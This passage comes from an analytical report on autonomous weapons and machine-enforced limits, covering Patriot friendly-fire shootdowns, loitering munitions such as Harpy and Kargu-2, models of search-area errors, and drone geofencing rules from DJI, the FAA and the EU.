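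The official summary instead emphasises that the command centre's staff had to launch quickly against what they took for an Iraqi missile. The two accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire at that moment, but in both, a person's order triggered the launch. If Hawley is right, the standby rule failed because the launch depended on both a person's order and the setting of a switch, and the person did not know how the switch was set.

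An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to get that approval, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that needed intercepting. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

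### A low error rate in a crowded sky

Patriot batteries made eleven engagements in these two groups, nine against real missiles and two that destroyed friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five was a mistake. The two losses amount to only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. But to reduce the share of mistaken engagements to one in a hundred, with the same nine missiles, the batteries could have hit no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 sorties.

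The Defense Science Board noted that with 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, Patriot radars had potentially millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even very rare failures could cause a death. It named three shortfalls. Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot, radar aircraft and warships did not share a common picture of the sky, which left a battery "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a war in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

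The proposed remedies included safe return corridors for aircraft and more control by operators. Corridors limit where friendly aircraft fly, so the system encounters fewer aircraft it could misclassify as targets, and the weapon itself doesn't have to change. Giving operators more control is harder. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley argues that a badly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic, even if it is officially described otherwise. The Army added oversight of firing decisions and began teaching trainees to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley found that the training was still too short and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests that departed from the script.

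### Can anyone write the conditions in advance?

In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who has studied artificial intelligence for decades, offered the Geneva talks a general explanation of why such weapons go wrong. Suchman first argues that a machine can direct itself only if its designers have unambiguously specified the conditions under which it should act. Military orders are deliberately less exact, because whoever gives them expects soldiers to interpret them on the spot.

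That interpretation draws on situational awareness, a soldier's understanding of what is happening around them. Suchman holds that nobody can fully specify this awareness in advance, especially in combat, where opponents try hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave. The law still relies on it. It defines a civilian essentially as someone who is not a combatant and leaves the rest to common sense, which a programmer cannot turn into a recognition rule. Suchman therefore doubts that a weapon that chooses human targets by itself could be lawful.

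Suchman also borrows a distinction from the computer scientist David Parnas. Software is correct if it carries out its specification, but simulated tests can never establish whether it can detect when that specification applies. The Tornado case illustrates the difference. The inquiry reported no malfunction in the Patriot's software, and the aircraft met the criteria. The computer applied its rule correctly, but the rule was wrong for Kuwait. The F/A-18 case fits less neatly because the radar data were false.

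Suchman's paper was about human targets and excluded defensive weapons that respond to "unambiguous signals" from an unmanned device that poses an imminent threat. The Tornado shootdown suggests that this exemption is too broad. Patriot's designers and users thought an object diving towards the battery and not answering was such a signal. It would have been nearly unambiguous if the sky had contained only missiles, but the sky was also full of returning aircraft. The same weapon running the same software can therefore qualify for the exemption in one place and not in another.

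The case also gives some support to Suchman's opponents. The RAF inquiry board asked for tighter criteria rather than concluding that the task was impossible, and criteria written for Iraq's missiles might well have excluded the Tornado. The crew did not supply the awareness that the machine lacked. They had no data link and were looking at a symbol that meant "missile", so they had little more information than the computer. A soldier's ability to interpret a rule in context helps little without information about that context. This is compatible with Suchman's paper, which describes autonomy as something that a particular arrangement of people and technology makes possible.

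### Settings for each deployment

Like Patriot, the US Navy's Aegis system, which connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles, can fire automatically. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, accept that designers cannot foresee every context and describe how Aegis crews deal with this. Before each deployment, a doctrine review board of officers and senior enlisted sailors goes through the coming mission and prepares a set of packages. Each package fixes how the system will behave in semi-automatic or fully automatic operation, and the captain can activate whichever one suits the situation.

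This lets people who know where the ship is going write the conditions, which would otherwise be written in a factory years earlier. A similar review for the Patriot batteries could have cut the list of anti-radiation missiles to those Iraq was known to have. It could also have put the batteries' positions and the aircraft's return routes on one map. The information for both steps was available before the war.

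Such a review could hardly have predicted that one Tornado's transponder would lose power, or that interference would produce a false missile track. It can still prepare for general kinds of faults, for instance with a package that requires a second source of identification whenever the data link is down. But somebody has to notice that the link is down and choose that package. Tighter criteria that exclude harmless aircraft may also exclude an enemy missile that the intelligence officers overlooked.

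### Later losses

Friendly fire in air defence has continued since 2003, and in several recent cases people rather than software appear to have decided to fire.

| Aircraft lost | What the shooters thought it was | Who or what fired |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, March 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | A Patriot crew, relying on the computer's classification |
| F/A-18C, April 2003 | Ballistic missile | A Patriot battery in automatic mode, after an officer's order (Hawley's account) |
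| F/A-18F, December 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missile | A cruiser, on its captain's decision |
| Three F-15Es, March 2026 | Not established | A Kuwaiti fighter, according to press reports |
| F-16, December 2026 | Under investigation | Another US aircraft |

In the best documented of the later cases, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18F on 22 December 2024 as the jet was coming in to land on an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The cruiser was defending the carrier against drones and missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group. Both crew members ejected safely. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

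TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* sets out the Navy's findings, many of which resemble what happened in 2003. The ship's IFF failed repeatedly, as did Link 16, the data link ships and aircraft use to share their positions. The sailors on watch did not know that the ship's own IFF was not working, just as the Tornado's crew in 2003 had not known that its transponder was dead. Some of the faults were in Aegis software and affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting the system's deficiencies.

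Preparation before a deployment helps little if the ship then misses the planning for the battle. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and took no part in planning the strike on Yemen that preceded the Houthi attack. The attack came earlier than the crew expected. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the investigation found a long pattern of rushed training.

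Even so, the investigators held the captain responsible. They concluded that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available, and was "neither responsible nor prudent". Calls to cease fire were unheard or ignored. The software faults helped to mislead the captain, but a person considered the target and chose to fire.

U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during the war with Iran. All six Americans aboard survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later reported that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. If they are right, a pilot fired, although the phrase "air defences" can suggest an automatic battery.

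On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 crashed after Iran had launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces near the Strait of Hormuz. *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting' by another US aircraft* (Toropin, 2026) reported that the pilot had ejected and was in good condition, and that the full investigation was continuing. On present evidence, neither of the 2026 incidents involved a battery selecting its own target, so they are not evidence against automatic fire. They do weaken the assumption that a human decision would have prevented the deaths of 2003.

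## Loitering munitions that search an area for a target

A loitering munition flies over an area until its sensors detect a target, then crashes into it. Its user chooses the area, sometimes without knowing whether there is a target inside. An air defence weapon such as the Patriot instead fires at whatever enters the sky around the place it guards. In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) attribute the wider acceptance of air defence weapons to their fixed position, the users beside them and their simple targets. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars, also has simple targets, but it has no fixed position and its users are not beside it.

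### Harpy, Harop and Brimstone

Israel Aerospace Industries built the Harpy after the 1982 war in Lebanon, in which Israeli forces had used decoy drones and radar-homing missiles against air defences. In the SIPRI survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) found only four loitering munitions in service that could find, track and attack a target with no human involvement after launch, all of them Israeli. Germany, Britain and the United States had started similar projects and cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because autonomous targeting was controversial. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

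Before a Harpy mission, the user enters coordinates or a route that set where the weapon may attack. The user can also load rules that rank some radars above others. The Harpy flies to the area, switches on a seeker that detects radar transmissions, and chooses which radar to hit and when. If it finds none of the preferred radars, it moves on to secondary targets, so a commander who approves a mission to destroy one important radar may also be approving strikes on lesser ones. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget".

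The newer Harpy NG can search for nine hours. This endurance is useful because a radar crew can switch off its transmitter, which leaves the seeker nothing to follow. A missile would fly past, but a loitering munition can wait for the crew to switch on again. A short time limit makes the weapon less effective, because a crew that knows the limit only has to keep its radar off until the limit expires. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find no target, but the self-destruct mechanism can fail, as the timers on mines do, and leave a live warhead wherever the weapon comes down.

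IAI's Harop has a camera and a data link, so an operator can watch the search. According to IAI's *HAROP* (2025), it can search for targets "in a designated area" for nine hours, supervised by a remote operator who can abort the attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the operator can abort until a few seconds before impact, and can then make the weapon resume loitering, order it to destroy itself or, in some cases, bring it back. They also report that the Harop has a fully autonomous mode, apparently reserved for attacks on air defences.

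Azerbaijan used Harops in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 to hit six Armenian military targets, reportedly with an operator in control. One target was a bus full of volunteers. A bus's shape and heat don't show whether it is a military target, so a person has to judge who is on board, and the operator needs a working data link to do that. IAI advertises the Harop as immune to satellite navigation jamming, which helps the weapon stay in its area but doesn't protect the data link.

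Brimstone is a British missile that aircraft launch at vehicles. It cannot circle, so its user limits the search by marking out a stretch of ground. CSIS, an American research institute, describes an indirect mode in which the target is out of the aircraft's sight at launch and the missile searches a pre-programmed "kill box". A briefing to the Precision Strike Association (2006) lists the settings: the target's position, where to start and stop searching, when to self-destruct, and the mode of attack. The trade publication Army Technology says users can keep the missile from searching for targets until it passes a given point, which lets it cross a village or friendly troops first. At an assumed speed of 400 metres per second, a search 8 kilometres long would last 20 seconds.

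Brimstone's radar searches for armoured vehicles and can reportedly reject cars, buses and buildings, but the operator must still judge beforehand whether civilians or friendly forces are inside the search area. Brimstone's designers had Cold War tank formations in mind, according to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*, and a search area drawn around an armoured column would contain little else. The makers later added laser guidance, which lets a person mark the target. The missile has since served in Afghanistan, Libya, Syria and Iraq. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2025) recommends combining laser and radar against fast vehicles in "cluttered environments", and the company still offers the fire-and-forget mode.

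| | Fixed before launch | Selected by the weapon | Length of search | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Area, route, ranking of radars | Which radar to hit, and when | Up to nine hours (Harpy NG) | Tries secondary targets; most weapons of this kind then self-destruct |
| Harop with an operator | Area and type of target | Possible targets, which the operator can refuse | Up to nine hours | The operator can order self-destruction or, in some cases, a return |
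| Brimstone, fire-and-forget | Box, start and stop points, type of vehicle | Which vehicle to hit | One flight across the box | Self-destructs as programmed |

### What happens during a two-hour search

Suppose that a loitering munition flies at 180 km/h and that its sensor covers a strip 2 kilometres wide. The speed is realistic: Breaking Defense's *Turkey's STM debuts new unmanned systems, is really open to Gulf collaboration* (2026) gives the same figure for the Kuzgun, a new Turkish model. The width and the other inputs in these examples are invented for illustration. If the weapon never crosses its own path, in two hours it sweeps

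2 km × 180 km/h × 2 h = 720 km²

This is roughly the area of Singapore. At the same rate, a nine-hour search would cover 3,240 square kilometres. A munition's endurance limits how long it can search, and makers tend to extend it. FlightGlobal's *Israel special* listed the Harop's endurance as six hours when IAI was still developing it.

Suppose the target is a lorry that can drive at 40 km/h, last seen 30 minutes before the search begins. It may be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 1,257 square kilometres (π × 20²). This area keeps growing while the weapon searches.

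| Time since the sighting | Distance the lorry may have gone | Area it may be in | Area swept so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (search begins) | 20 km | 1,257 km² | 0 |
| 1 hour 30 minutes | 60 km | 11,310 km² | 360 km² |
| 2 hours 30 minutes | 100 km | 31,416 km² | 720 km² |

The area the weapon has searched grows in proportion to time, while the area that might contain the lorry grows with the square of time. After two hours, the weapon has searched about 2% of the area where the lorry might be. This is the worst case, since lorries mostly keep to roads and may stop. If there is a single road with no turnings, the lorry is somewhere on a 40-kilometre stretch when the search begins, and the weapon can fly that distance in 13 minutes. But other lorries use the same road. By the time the weapon finds one, the original sighting is weak evidence that it is the right one, so the commander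 is in effect relying on the target profile alone.

The expected number of mistakes also grows faster than the length of the search. The model of false engagements in the first section included every lookalike that arrived during a mission. A weapon that keeps moving over new ground passes each spot only once, on average halfway through the mission, when half of the lookalikes have arrived. The formula therefore becomes E = pA(d + rT/2). With a 0.001 chance of mistaking each lookalike for a target, 0.5 lookalikes per square kilometre at launch and one more arriving per square kilometre per hour, a one-hour search produces 0.36 expected mistakes and a two-hour search 1.08. Doubling the time triples the figure because the weapon covers twice as much ground and more lookalikes have arrived, on average, by the time it passes each spot. A munition with one warhead can make only one of these mistakes,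 but a longer search makes it more likely to hit something harmless before it finds its target.

Users can stop the search area from growing with flight time by confining the weapon to a set area. If that area is 60 square kilometres, a two-hour search covers it twelve times, once every ten minutes. The time limit then determines how outdated the commander's information about the area can become. By the end of the search, a fixed radar will still be in place, but a convoy of refugees may have stopped beside it.

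### Radars as a target type

The argument for letting a Harpy search a wide area depends on what it attacks. Radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles are military objectives by nature and remain so for the whole mission. They are rare compared with lorries, and their transmissions make them detectable. In the model, if lookalikes are a hundred times scarcer, a commander can search a hundred times the area in the same period with the same expected number of mistakes. This advantage explains why armed forces accepted autonomy for these targets earlier than for others.

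But the model counts only strikes on the wrong object. A Harpy can hit the radar its user intended and still kill people next to it. Air defence crews may set up a radar beside a clinic or on the roof of an apartment building, and civilian airports and weather services also run radars. A radar's signal can reveal its type and direction but not who is nearby, so the seeker cannot collect the facts needed to judge proportionality. Kayser and Pletsch hold that users must know which civilians, civilian structures and enemy units are in the area, and must be able to limit how long the weapon operates, where it operates and which types of target it can attack.

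IAI advertises on its product page that users can launch the Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". A commander who does not know where the radar is cannot check what is near it, and must instead be satisfied that a strike would be acceptable anywhere in the area the radar might be. That may be possible at sea or in an empty desert. Across 720 square kilometres of farmland and towns, it would take so much surveillance that the radar would probably be found in the process. The commander could exclude the towns from the search area, but a defender who noticed would have a reason to move radars into them. A narrow target type therefore justifies a larger search area only where the commander already knows that few people live there.

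Manufacturers are also widening the range of targets. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a smaller weapon with both a camera and a radar seeker, capable of "automatic search and engagement" of fixed and moving targets "of all types". IAI stresses, in a statement quoted by Janes, that operators can stop an attack at any stage. The Turkish company STM (2025) has added a seeker for radio signals in general to its Kargu, a small attack drone with rotors. In a field test, the Kargu located the pilot of a first-person-view drone, a type steered through a video feed, and dived on the target under an operator's control.

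The Kargu's new seeker, like the Harpy's, finds targets by detecting their radio emissions, but the argument for giving the Harpy wide limits does not apply to it. Hobbyists and farmers also fly drones by radio, and STM lists the detection of "friendly and enemy" emissions among the seeker's features. Someone is also usually holding a drone's controller, and Kayser and Pletsch would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a person's legal status can change with their conduct and circumstances.

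### The Kargu-2 in Libya

An earlier version of this drone became the most cited example of an autonomous weapon in combat. In 2020, the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli was fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo on the country, reported that supply convoys and Haftar's retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

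According to the EurAsian Times, the report made headlines around the world as an allegation that a Kargu-2 had attacked soldiers without human control, but the Panel had written less than that. In its sentence about the convoys and retreating troops, the word "or" leaves open which kind of weapon made any given attack. In the next paragraph, the Panel went further, writing that unmanned combat aircraft and autonomous weapons had both continually harassed the retreating units, but it named the Kargu-2 only as an example of a class of weapon. The phrase "programmed to" describes how someone had set the weapons up, and the Panel did not identify a particular strike that a Kargu-2 had carried out in that way. It also did not say that one had killed anybody, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out. The "significant casualties" the Panel mentioned were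 Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems.

STM denied the allegation. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack at any time before the strike. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field", but insisted that Turkish forces always have a clear procedure for the final order and that a person controls the flight to the target.

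STM's product descriptions leave it unclear whether the Kargu can attack without an operator. *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone*, which sUAS News published in 2020, before the Panel reported, carried an STM description that mentioned "both autonomous and manual modes" and machine learning on board. STM's later brochure, *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, describes only the navigation as autonomous and the strike as "fully performed by the operator". STM may have changed the drone, changed only the text, or meant only navigation by "autonomous" from the start. It uses the word loosely. Its 2025 announcement calls the radio-seeking Kargu "fully autonomous" but reports that an operator controlled the attack. A 2023 post on the ICRC's blog warns that much of the public information about loitering munitions comes from their makers, and cites the Kargu-2 as an example of how such information can serve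 commercial agendas.

The Panel had little other evidence. Its listed sources for the fighting were confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, published analyses and social media. Turkey did not give it detailed answers about arms transfers. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* traces the claim to a single confidential source cited in a footnote, but that footnote belongs to a different sentence, about the jamming of Haftar's drones. The sentences about autonomous attacks have no footnote, so readers cannot tell which of the Panel's sources supports them. *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, published by the French site Theatrum Belli, notes that the war and the pandemic forced the Panel to gather most of its evidence from a distance. It argues that without equipment to intercept the drones'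 radio traffic, it would be hard to establish that they had flown with full autonomy.

Even intercepted radio signals might not have shown whether an operator ordered the attack or the drone attacked on its own. A drone can send video to an operator who never gives an order to attack. A lack of radio signals can mean that the drone was designed to work alone or that someone was jamming it, and some drones complete an attack after losing their link. Wreckage can identify the model, but the crater would look the same whether or not an operator ordered the attack. The best evidence would be the settings and commands stored in the ground station, which belonged to one of the parties to the war.

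### Checking a limit that depends on a software mode

Suppose an army allows its drones to attack autonomously only outside towns and for no more than 20 minutes. An outsider who finds the wreckage can check the location and, with video or witnesses, perhaps how long the drone operated. But the rule applies only if the drone was attacking autonomously, and the outsider cannot see which mode it was in. Limits on mines are much easier to check, because an inspector can take a sample from a production lot and test the timers. Testing a sample of drones would show only what the software did that day, and an update could change it.

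The South Korean company DODAAM introduced three modes for its Super aEgis II, a robotic gun, after customers worried about mistakes: one in which a person must approve each shot, one in which a person can override the gun, and one with no live supervision. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported that every user had chosen the first mode, but their only source was the company.

Limits built into the hardware are easier to check. STM lists the radio-seeking Kargu's endurance as 25 minutes, and the battery imposes that limit whether or not anyone is monitoring the drone. An investigator could measure the endurance of a captured drone to put an upper bound on how long it could search by itself, even without knowing which mode its owners had used. For a weapon with the Harpy NG's endurance, that bound would be nine hours, which is too long to be reassuring.

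Armed forces can keep records to check their own compliance, but a loitering munition destroys its memory when it strikes. If it has no radio link, it sends back no data after launch, and the only surviving record is what people entered beforehand: the area, the start and stop times, the target types, the mode and the software version. Storing this record in a form that the crew cannot alter would let a military investigator compare a strike with its authorisation. It would help outsiders only if the government agreed to show it to them, which is why proposals for verification keep coming up in the Geneva talks.

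Buyers have more leverage, because they can insist on inspecting the software and leaving out modes they do not want. STM has sold the Kargu to a European NATO country, according to Janes. If a buyer keeps the autonomous mode, its commanders should set the search area and duration as if no one will be supervising the drone. For example, they might allow a supervised Kargu to search 20 square kilometres around a village, but an unsupervised one only 2. If they authorise 20 and the link fails or a soldier selects the wrong mode, the drone will search ten times the area they considered safe without supervision.

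## Geofences on civilian drones

A civilian camera drone can hold its position in wind, follow a route and fly back to its launch point by itself. For more than a decade, drones from the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest maker, had a geofence that kept them away from airports, prisons and government buildings. No regulator required the geofence, and in January 2025 DJI replaced its enforced no-fly zones in the United States with warnings. The geofence's history shows how a built-in limit on location works and why a manufacturer might remove one.

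### From stored map to response

A geofence uses a map stored on the drone or in the app that controls it. Each zone on the map is a circle or polygon with a floor and a ceiling, and some zones also have a start and end time. The software estimates the drone's position, mostly from GPS or other satellite signals. To test whether that position is inside a polygon, a program can draw an imaginary line outwards from it and count how many times the line crosses the boundary. If the number is odd, the drone is inside.

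The software checks the drone's present position and also projects its path a few seconds ahead, because checking the position alone would trigger a response too late. If the path enters a forbidden zone, the software can stop the drone, send it back to its launch point or land it. Before a flight, it can keep the motors from starting. Each response in the air can cause harm in the wrong place. A hovering drone drains its battery, the straight line home may cross another forbidden zone, and a landing may end on a motorway. The choice is hardest when the authorities close the airspace around a drone that is already flying.

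If the satellite signal fails, the software cannot locate the drone on its map. Designers must decide in advance whether the drone then hovers, lands or keeps flying without a geofence. This decision matters most in war, where armies jam the signal.

Some geofences keep a machine inside an area, as when a crop-spraying drone is confined to one field. Driverless taxis have service areas that work in a similar way. DJI's geofences instead kept drones out of particular places. A prison missing from a keep-out map is open to every drone, so the people who draw the map must list every sensitive site in the country and keep the list current. The people who draw a keep-in fence need to know only one area well, because places they haven't examined stay closed.

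Some geofences are enforced and override the pilot's controls, while others are advisory and display a message, leaving the decision to the pilot.

### How much room a geofence needs

A drone cannot stop instantly, so a keep-in fence has to act some distance inside the true boundary. That margin, m, has three parts:

m = e + vt + v²/(2a)

Here e is the error in the estimated position, v is the drone's speed over the ground, t is the delay before it starts to brake, and a is its deceleration. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a drone flies at 20 metres per second with a position error of 5 metres, a delay of 1 second and braking at 4 metres per second squared. The margin is then

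5 + 20 + 50 = 75 metres

In a square field 200 metres wide, the drone loses 75 metres on each side. It can use a square 50 metres wide, about 6% of the field. With the other inputs unchanged, lower speeds give these results:

| Speed (m/s) | Margin (m) | Width of usable square (m) | Share of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 174 | 75% |
| 10 | 27.5 | 145 | 53% |
| 15 | 48 | 104 | 27% |
| 20 | 75 | 50 | 6% |

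Braking distance takes up two thirds of the margin at the highest speed and grows with the square of the speed, so slowing down helps far more than better positioning. Perfect positioning would widen the usable square from 50 metres to only 60, while halving the speed would widen it to 145. Designers can recover much of the field by lowering the speed limit as the drone approaches the edge. With these inputs, a drone 20 metres from the boundary could safely fly at about 7.5 metres per second.

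A tailwind can make the field too small. If it raises the ground speed from 20 to 30 metres per second, the margin nearly doubles to 147.5 metres. A fixed-wing drone needs a larger margin at the same speed because it has to turn rather than stop. At 20 metres per second, with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, its turning radius is 100 metres. Adding the position error and the delay gives a margin of 125 metres, more than half the width of the field.

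The margin around a forbidden site extends outwards, so a prison 200 metres square would need a closed zone 350 metres square, about three times the area. The extra ground may belong to neighbours who have the right to fly there.

### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI (2025) dates its geofencing system, called GEO, to 2013, when consumer drones were new and there were few formal rules for flying them. The company meant it to keep customers from accidentally flying into restricted airspace.

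In January 2015, a government employee accidentally crashed a drone, apparently a DJI Phantom, in the grounds of the White House. Within days, according to Fortune's *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash* (2015), DJI was releasing an update that disabled flights over Washington and fenced off more than 10,000 airports. But most owners could decline the update and lose nothing except later features, so the new fence covered only drones whose owners accepted the update.

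DJI based its airport zones on an international standard for aerodromes, and these zones did not always match the airspace boundaries published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its system also included temporary restrictions, such as those over wildfires and large events. These required a recent download, because an old map could not include a fire that had started that morning.

Pilots with a good reason to enter a geofenced zone needed an exception. The FAA runs an automated service, LAANC, that can immediately approve a flight near an airport. DJI acknowledges that customers with this approval still had to apply to the company for an unlocking licence and wait for an employee to review the request. A private manufacturer could therefore delay a flight that the government had already approved, and some of the people waiting were police officers and rescue crews.

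### From blocking to warning

On 13 January 2025 DJI began replacing its own zones in the United States with FAA data. Former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts the pilot but does not block the flight. DJI had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries in 2024, starting with those that had official maps in a standard format, such as Belgium, Germany and France.

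The company gave three reasons: regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, official data would end the confusion between two maps, and manual unlocking delayed urgent work. It added that regulators had never made geofencing compulsory and had relied instead on LAANC, training and Remote ID, a radio broadcast that works like a number plate.

The delays to emergency crews were a real problem, but they and the mismatched maps were reasons to improve the geofence as much as to remove it. DJI could have enforced the FAA's map and tried to unlock drones automatically whenever LAANC approved a flight. This would have been difficult because controlled airspace around a city airport includes many places where the FAA routinely lets drones fly. Each missing or late approval would have grounded a lawful flight, and DJI would have been held responsible.

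DJI also says that GEO was always an educational tool and never an enforcement tool. Its own description of the unlocking process contradicts this, since a drone that will not fly until its pilot has a licence is enforcing a restriction. DJI's statement that there was "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe is also weak support. The company gives no figures, and serious collisions are so rare that a year without one would prove little.

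Brendan Schulman, formerly DJI's head of policy, called the change "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy with a potentially enormous impact". In a post quoted in Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in* (2025), he was most concerned about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. An enforced fence helps these pilots most. It does little against someone determined to get past it, because owners can remove such limits, but it does stop newcomers who have never heard of controlled airspace. An alert may not stop them, because they can dismiss it.

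Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* raises a different worry, that shops will sell anyone the drone model that soldiers in Ukraine use for reconnaissance and bombing. Hunterbrook is a news outlet with an investment affiliate, so its framing warrants some caution. The argument is also weaker than Schulman's, because an attacker has the strongest motive to remove a geofence.

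A few days before DJI's change, a DJI drone weighing under 250 grams hit a Super Scooper aircraft that was dropping water on the Los Angeles wildfires. The collision damaged the aircraft's wing and put it out of service for a time. The old system still covered light drones then, but it failed to stop this one, perhaps because the drone's map lacked the temporary restriction over the fire or because somebody had overridden the fence. Critics soon cited the collision, and Engadget presented it as an example of what could happen without the fence, although DJI's change cannot have caused it.

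The collision is better evidence against relying on Remote ID alone. Remote ID helps the police find a pilot after a collision but doesn't prevent one. Pilots can also switch it off on drones this light, and the drone in Los Angeles may not have been broadcasting.

### Rules for flights beyond sight

The FAA still does not require manufacturers to lock pilots out of restricted airspace, as Jalopnik's *DJI Will No Longer Stop You From Flying Your Drone Over Airports* pointed out when DJI removed its locks. But in August 2025 the agency proposed a regulation, Part 108, under which it would approve in advance the areas where drones may fly beyond the operator's sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, that the final version was still under federal review.

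Part 108 would cover work such as parcel delivery, crop spraying and surveying, mostly at or below 400 feet. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators would draw the boundaries of the area where they want to fly, estimate the number of flights a day and mark the take-off, landing and loading sites. They would also have to ensure radio coverage and plan for a lost connection. The FAA would then approve or refuse the area.

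People's safety would depend heavily on the approved area. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) notes that the FAA expects these flights to be mainly autonomous, with little or no involvement from the person supervising, and does not plan to require a pilot's certificate. The proposal bans flights over large open-air gatherings. It also sets five categories of population density, with stricter conditions as density rises, so two areas of the same size could have very different rules.

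Other aircraft may still fly in an area approved for drones. Drones would have to give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position. In some places, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to drones. This idea was so contentious that the FAA reopened public comments on it in January 2026. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning to prevent collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

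Drone companies object to the approvals themselves. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes a coalition that includes the Drone Service Providers Alliance as saying that reviewing every area "effectively becomes another waiver system", the slow process that Part 108 is supposed to replace. Commenters wanted clear criteria that operators could apply themselves. That would be faster and makes sense for a fenced quarry where the operator controls who enters. It is riskier over a suburb, where the company that profits from a larger area would also judge whether that area is safe.

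The proposal would require operators to report malfunctions that send a drone into an unauthorised area, along with each drone's total flight hours. This could make area limits easier to evaluate, because the FAA could calculate how often such failures occur per flight hour, whereas failure rates for scattered mines are hard to establish.

In the EU, each member state maps its own zones. The Irish Aviation Authority's page *UAS Geographic Zones* covers Ireland's. EU rules require several classes of drone to have geo-awareness, a function that compares the drone's position with official zone data and alerts the pilot to a likely breach. Manufacturers may add a function that stops the drone from entering a zone, but they do not have to. The rules require more than a warning for one standard type of flight beyond the pilot's sight, over controlled ground in thinly populated areas, where the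 drone must be able to keep itself within a programmed volume of airspace.

The rules for small drones may tighten. Fred (2026) reported proposals in September for new requirements on drones over 100 grams, in *Réglementation européenne*, an article on the French drone site Helicomicro. The requirements would cover many models that manufacturers keep just below 250 grams.

### Who draws the map and who grants exceptions

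In 2016 Congress told the FAA to let the owners of sensitive sites request restrictions on drones overhead, and the agency published its proposal ten years later. The FAA's *Designation Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft* (2026) would open the process to permanent sites in 16 sectors, including chemical plants, dams and power stations. The owner would have to show a need, the public would have at least 30 days to comment, and the FAA would decide. In one of the proposal's scenarios, more than 9,000 sites obtain a restriction.

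The zone would be a legal designation without a physical or electronic barrier, and it would not permit the owner to jam or capture drones. If a drone flew in, the owner would call the police. *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a standard zone would generally end at the property line. If such a zone were turned into an enforced fence and the software reacted only at that line, the drone in the margin calculation could end up 75 metres inside the site.

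These zones would last five years, so manufacturers would have time to update their maps. Other restrictions take effect without notice. On 16 October 2026, three federal departments banned unauthorised drones within one nautical mile of the Mexican border, up to 400 feet. According to *DHS, DOT and Department of War Impose Drone Flight Restriction* (2026), the ban took effect the day they announced it. A pilot flying near the border that day with an app last updated the day before would have broken the rule without seeing a warning.

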